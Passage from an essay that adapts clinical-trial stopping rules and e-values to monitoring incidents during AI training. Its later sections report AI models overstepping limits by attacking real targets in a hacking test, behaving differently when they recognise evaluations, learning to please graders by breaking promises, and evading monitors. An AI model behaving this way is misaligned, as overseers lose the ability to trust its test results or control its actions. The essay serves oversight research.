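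Some trials set a tolerated rate in a similar way. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the protocol for a trial of vein widening in people with multiple sclerosis, set the maximum acceptable rate of serious adverse events at 4% of patients. The investigators would consider stopping if the results made it at least 90% probable that the true rate was above 4%. For example, they would consider stopping after five such events among the first 70 patients.

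In the invented run, if the true rate is exactly 0.5%, the standard deviation of the count at one checkpoint is the square root of 2,000 × 0.005 × 0.995, or about 3.15. The z-score is the count minus the expected 10, divided by 3.15.

The committee could use either of two boundaries from the era of the propranolol trial, each set for five looks. To stop training at the first look, O'Brien-Fleming requires a z-score of 4.56, which means 25 incidents, while Pocock requires 2.41, or 18 incidents. Under O'Brien-Fleming, training would continue after 24 incidents, almost two and a half times the tolerated number.

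If the true rate at the first checkpoint were already 1%, twice what the committee tolerates, the O'Brien-Fleming rule would have a 16% chance of stopping the run there, compared with 70% for Pocock's. The O'Brien-Fleming rule is a poor choice for monitoring harm here, as it would have been in the arrhythmia trial.

### When the third checkpoint goes wrong

Suppose the first two checkpoints produce 10 incidents each and the third produces 20. The committee can pool the results, as in a clinical trial, or judge each checkpoint separately.

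| Checkpoint | Incidents | Total so far | Expected total | Pooled z-score | O'Brien-Fleming boundary | z-score of this checkpoint alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4.56 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 3.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 1.83 | 2.63 | 3.17 |

The pooled z-score of 1.83 is below both the O'Brien-Fleming boundary of 2.63 and the Pocock boundary of 2.41. Training would continue under either rule, although the latest model misbehaves twice as often as the committee agreed to tolerate.

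Judged alone, the third checkpoint has a z-score of 3.17. With so few incidents the z-score is only approximate, so the committee should calculate the exact probability. If the true incident rate were 0.5%, a checkpoint would produce 20 or more incidents about 0.34% of the time. A committee that accepts a 2.5% false alarm rate for the whole run can allow each of the five checkpoints a fifth of that, or 0.5%. The third checkpoint's probability is below this limit, so the committee would call for a halt. With 19 incidents it would not, because the probability of 19 or more is about 0.7%.

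The two methods disagree because the boundaries were designed for a treatment that stays the same. In the formulas from *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, every look measures the same fixed effect, so the early data help to estimate it. Training changes the model between checkpoints, so the first two checkpoints' results describe earlier versions of the model, and including their 4,000 tasks dilutes the bad result from the third. The aducanumab trials had a milder form of this problem when Biogen changed the dose partway through.

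Pooling incidents across checkpoints can hide a recent increase. If the first two checkpoints had produced only four incidents each, the 20 at the third would bring the total to 28, still below the expected 30. If the jump to 20 came at the fifth checkpoint after four counts of 10, the final pooled z-score would be 1.42, and the run would finish without crossing the last boundary of 2.04.

But separate tests can miss a slow deterioration. Suppose the counts were 12, 14, 16, 18 and 19. None of them reaches 20, so the separate tests would never halt the run. The O'Brien-Fleming rule halts the run if the running total is at least about 14 above expectation at any checkpoint. It would stop this run at the fourth checkpoint, where the total is 60 against an expected 40.

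The committee could use both rules and stop the run if either were triggered. The combined false alarm rate would be roughly 4% at most, and the committee would have to accept that or make both rules a little stricter. It would have to choose before seeing any results, as with aducanumab's futility rule.

### Tests that allow a look at any time

Testers may want to check the results before a planned look, while the tasks are still running, or add more tasks after a suspicious result. Ordinary significance tests do not allow for these extra looks. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes tests that remain valid however often testers look and whatever their reason for stopping.

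They explain these tests as a betting game. A sceptic who doubts that the rate is 0.5% starts with one unit of money and bets against it, at odds that would be fair if the rate were 0.5%. If the rate is 0.5%, no betting strategy has an expected profit, so a large profit is evidence that the rate is something else. The sceptic's money at any moment is called the e-value.

The best bet depends on what the sceptic suspects instead. Someone who suspects a rate of 1% should let each task multiply the money by the probability of its result at 1%, divided by its probability at 0.5%. A task with an incident then doubles the money, because 0.01 is twice 0.005. A task without one multiplies it by 0.99/0.995, a loss of about half a per cent. After 2,000 tasks with x incidents, the e-value is:

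e = 2ˣ × (0.99/0.995)²⁰⁰⁰⁻ˣ

The odds are fair because, at a true rate of 0.5%, the average multiplier is 0.005 × 2 + 0.995 × (0.99/0.995), which is exactly 1. The sceptic, who started with one unit, has 0.045 units left if there are ten incidents at a checkpoint and about 49 units if there are twenty.

The limit for the e-value comes from Ville's inequality. If the rate really is 0.5%, the chance that the e-value ever reaches a given number is at most one divided by that number, so a limit of 40 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 2.5%. This holds however often testers check, so they can watch the e-value continuously.

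The committee planned five separate tests, so if it splits the 2.5% equally, each test gets 0.5% and the limit is 200. The third checkpoint's 49 does not reach that limit, though it would have passed the limit of 40 that would apply if the committee had planned to test only that checkpoint. A single checkpoint would need 23 incidents to pass 200, compared with 20 for the exact test, so being able to look at any time requires three more incidents.

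A committee that fixes the number of looks in advance can use a lower limit. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains that the usual limit is stricter than necessary when monitoring has an end point set in advance. If the committee continues past that point, it may lose control of the false alarm rate.

E-values do not solve the problem of the changing model by themselves. A sceptic who kept betting the same money throughout would have about 0.002 of it left after two checkpoints, and the third would only bring that back to 0.10. The sceptic could instead divide the money into five equal parts and begin betting one part at each checkpoint. The total would then be about 11 after the third checkpoint. If the fourth also produced 20 incidents, the total would rise to about 500, far above 40. This method needs one more checkpoint than the exact test did, but it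 can also build up evidence from a smaller, lasting increase.

E-values are most useful here because they let testers go back to the same checkpoint and add new evidence. A trial's committee cannot do this, because patients can take a drug for the first time only once. After seeing an e-value of 49, the committee overseeing the training run could pause it and test the saved copy on 2,000 new tasks. Another 20 incidents would multiply the e-value by 49, to about 2,400. If the new tasks produced only 10 incidents, the e-value would fall to about 2.2, and the committee could let training continue.

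If 12 of the first 500 tasks at a checkpoint led to incidents, the e-value would already be about 350, and testers could halt the run without waiting for the other 1,500.

### Choosing how many false alarms to accept

Because a paused run can resume, its committee could accept a higher false-alarm rate than the 2.5% or 5% usual in trials to catch more real problems. The table gives exact results for rules that stop the run when any single checkpoint reaches a certain count.

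| Incidents that trigger a halt | Chance of a false alarm in the whole run | Chance of catching a true rate of 1% at one checkpoint | Chance of catching a true rate of 1.5% at one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22% | 84% | Over 99% |
| 18 | 7% | 70% | 99% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 53% | 98% |
| 25 | 0.02% | 16% | 84% |

A limit of 20 would catch a doubled rate 53% of the time. Lowering it to 18 would raise that to 70%, but about one sound run in 14 would have a false alarm. Many developers could tolerate this if a false alarm meant only a few days' pause while testers gave the checkpoint new tasks. It would be harder to justify if each alarm led to weeks of argument.

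*Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar choice in Merck's large trial of a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. An earlier vaccine from another company had caused intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part. Merck's planners let the safety board consider stopping whenever the vaccinated group had significantly more cases of intussusception at the ordinary 5% level, and deliberately did not correct for repeated looks at the data. In simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of crossing this boundary. A vaccine as harmful as the earlier one had an 85% or 91% chance, depending on which study of the earlier vaccine the planners used.

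More tasks would reduce both kinds of error. With 8,000 tasks per checkpoint instead of 2,000, the committee would expect 40 incidents at the tolerated rate and could set its limit at 58. The chance of catching a doubled rate would rise from 53% to over 99%, and the false alarm rate would stay below 2.5%. Running the extra automated tasks would cost far less than enrolling four times as many patients in a trial.

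The extra tasks must be substantially different, though, because these calculations all assume that each task is an independent chance for an incident. If the developer makes 2,000 tasks by lightly rewording 100 originals, a model that misbehaves on one version will probably misbehave on several others. If this clustering doubled the variance of the count, the third checkpoint's z-score would fall from 3.17 to 2.24, and the result would no longer pass the 0.5% limit. The committee would have to estimate the clustering from earlier models before setting the boundary.

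### Doing without a control group

The invented run has no untreated group, so it compares each checkpoint with a fixed rate. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, note that trials without a control group may similarly compare adverse events with historical rates, but warn that the disease or its complications may have changed since those rates were recorded.

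*Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* describes a method for a sponsor that is still blinded and so cannot compare the groups. In its hypothetical trial of 120 patients, a serious side effect is acceptable at an overall rate of 5% and unacceptable above 21%. The sponsor monitors the overall rate with a test based on the same ratio of probabilities as the e-value above. If the rate crosses the boundary, the sponsor calls an extra committee meeting instead of waiting months for the next one. A similar rule could work during training. An automatic count could trigger a review, without having to halt the run itself, and people would decide within a day or two whether to stop it.

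*Sequential Event Rate Monitoring*, which presents a recent method for trials, suggests setting the fixed rate to the proportion of adverse events expected in the patient population. A developer has no such population for a new model, so it would have to decide what rate of unauthorised actions it is willing to tolerate. Even at a rate of 0.5%, a model that carried out ten million real tasks would take about 50,000 unauthorised actions.

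The rate also depends heavily on the test. In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. A committee could act on a rate that high without calculating a z-score. But the same model might take very few unauthorised actions in office tasks, so a tolerated rate means little unless the set of tasks stays the same.

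An earlier checkpoint could serve as a rough control. Comparing the third checkpoint's 20 incidents with the second's 10 gives a z-score of 10 divided by the square root of 30, or 1.83. This is well below the 3.17 from the fixed rate because chance now affects both counts. But the developer still has the earlier checkpoint and can test it on more tasks. If that checkpoint produced 100 incidents in 20,000 tasks, the comparison would give a z-score of about 2.9.

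Testing both checkpoints on the same day, with the same tools, also shows whether the test has changed. If a software update made it easier to take an unauthorised action by accident, both counts would rise. However, this comparison detects only a change between checkpoints. If the earlier one was already dangerous, the later one could match it and look safe, so the committee would also need the fixed limit.

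### Events too rare to count

An unauthorised action in a test can be as minor as opening the wrong folder. The actions that matter most, such as sabotaging the company's safety systems, should be far less common. Suppose a checkpoint takes such an action once in 10,000 tasks. A test with 2,000 tasks has an 18% chance of including at least one case, and testers would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. Over ten million tasks in real use, the model would do it about 1,000 times.

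The rotavirus trial shows what detecting such rates can require. The earlier vaccine had caused about one extra case of intussusception per 10,000 infants, and the trials before its approval had not revealed the link. Merck's trial therefore enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites and took four years. Even so, Heyse and colleagues report that the planners expected only eight cases among the first 60,000 infants if the vaccine was harmless. The trial was feasible because doctors knew which illness to look for and when it was likely to appear.

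AI testers can run 30,000 tasks much faster than that, but they have to invent situations in which the model could take a rare and serious action and has an apparent incentive to do so. If none of the tasks offers a real opportunity to sabotage a safety system, running a million of them will produce no incidents and won't show whether the model would sabotage one given the chance.

One remedy is to agree that a single severe incident will pause the run, much as one escape led to OpenAI's September pause. Such a rule covers only events that someone thought to list and that a monitor can detect.

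The committee could also count milder actions that might come before a severe one, such as probing the limits of a restricted environment. These are common enough to show a trend. But they are surrogates, like the premature heartbeats in the arrhythmia trial, so developers could train a model to stop probing without making it less dangerous.

### Models that recognise the test

A model's behaviour in a test can depend on whether it recognises the test, whereas a patient's knowledge of a trial's stopping rule does not affect whether they have a heart attack. Suppose the true rate of unauthorised actions doubles from 0.5% to 1% between two checkpoints. Over the same period, the model learns to recognise half the test tasks and takes no unauthorised actions in those. Testers would count about 10 incidents at each checkpoint and conclude that the rate had not changed.

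An informal experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for this comparison and called the findings very tentative. If recognition reduced incidents by the same factor in the invented run, a checkpoint with a true rate of 2%, four times the tolerated rate, would produce about eight incidents and pass easily.

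Developers can partly measure how often models respond to a test as a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found that the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers cannot tell how far to adjust the results.

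The change need not make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied made worse safety decisions in OpenAI's tests than in comparable cases from real use. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions. That may help explain the drop peralice found, because the added line also revealed that the benchmark was about behaviour.

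A stopping boundary can therefore miss a real problem if the model guesses the test's purpose correctly, or raise a false alarm if it guesses wrongly. Taking more measurements does not help, because the error is in what the test measures and affects every task the same way.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Reinforcement learning may make this worse as a run goes on. It reinforces whatever behavior earns a high score, so a model could learn to work out what the grader rewards instead of what its developers intended. As long as the two match, the model's answers look the same either way.

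In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task even when that required dishonesty, and the other implied that it rewarded honesty. They then gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

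They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's model o3 that included no safety training. At an early checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy did so 24% of the time. At a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a broader set of programming tests, later checkpoints also sided more with the grader, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

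The late checkpoint's 9% is as worrying for a monitoring committee as its 87%. If the committee had tested only a model that believed honesty would earn a high score, it would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9% during training and probably concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

The method could be a useful interim test. The two copies start from the same checkpoint and differ only in the documents they are then trained on, so each acts as a control for the other. This is the closest a training run comes to a randomised comparison. Before the run, a committee could set a limit on the gap between the copies, then measure that gap at every checkpoint.

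The test would require training two copies further each time, and it measures only one tendency. Højmark and colleagues also give examples of models that recognised a test of this kind and sided with users or the company for that reason. They taught the beliefs through training documents instead of stating them in the instructions, partly to make such recognition less likely, but a more capable model might still recognise the test.

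### Protecting the count

AISI reported in December that models are getting harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the common practice of using one model to check another's actions and written reasoning. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that recent models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, and sometimes behave differently when a monitor is present.

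This affects the invented run because an incident counts only if a person or a monitor notices it. If a monitor catches 90% of unauthorised actions at the first checkpoint and 45% at the third, the count will stay the same even if the true rate has doubled. Testers could measure the monitor's performance at every checkpoint by sampling the tasks it did not flag, as METR could do at OpenAI. That takes a lot of skilled work, and people may also miss an action whose purpose the model never wrote down.

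The committee also needs to decide in advance which incidents count towards the limit. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the hacking challenge in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Without such a rule, a developer facing 20 incidents could excuse five because the model mentioned a simulation, and so stay under the limit.

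Keeping the tasks secret and replacing them regularly would make them harder to recognise. Counts from different sets of tasks are not directly comparable, so testers would also have to give the new tasks to an earlier checkpoint. Testers could also count incidents in the model's ordinary training tasks, which it has less reason to see as a safety test. It may still know that a grader is scoring it, and this knowledge is what influenced the model's behaviour in Højmark and colleagues' experiment.

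OpenAI has started tracking the gap between how models behave in tests and in real use, according to Hsu and Arnesen. This could show which tests predict behaviour well, but only after people have used a model for real work. A checkpoint in the middle of training has not been used this way, and the gap measured on the previous model may not apply to it.

A committee could instead set a second limit, on how often recognising the test influences the model's choices. It might agree before the run that if this happens in more than, say, 20% of tasks, a low count is no longer reassuring and training will pause until testers have built better tasks or found other evidence. Anthropic reported 43% for Mythos 5.2, well over that limit, so a rule like this could stop many runs at once. The rule would also depend on tools that read a model's internal states, and nobody yet knows how much recognition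 those tools miss.
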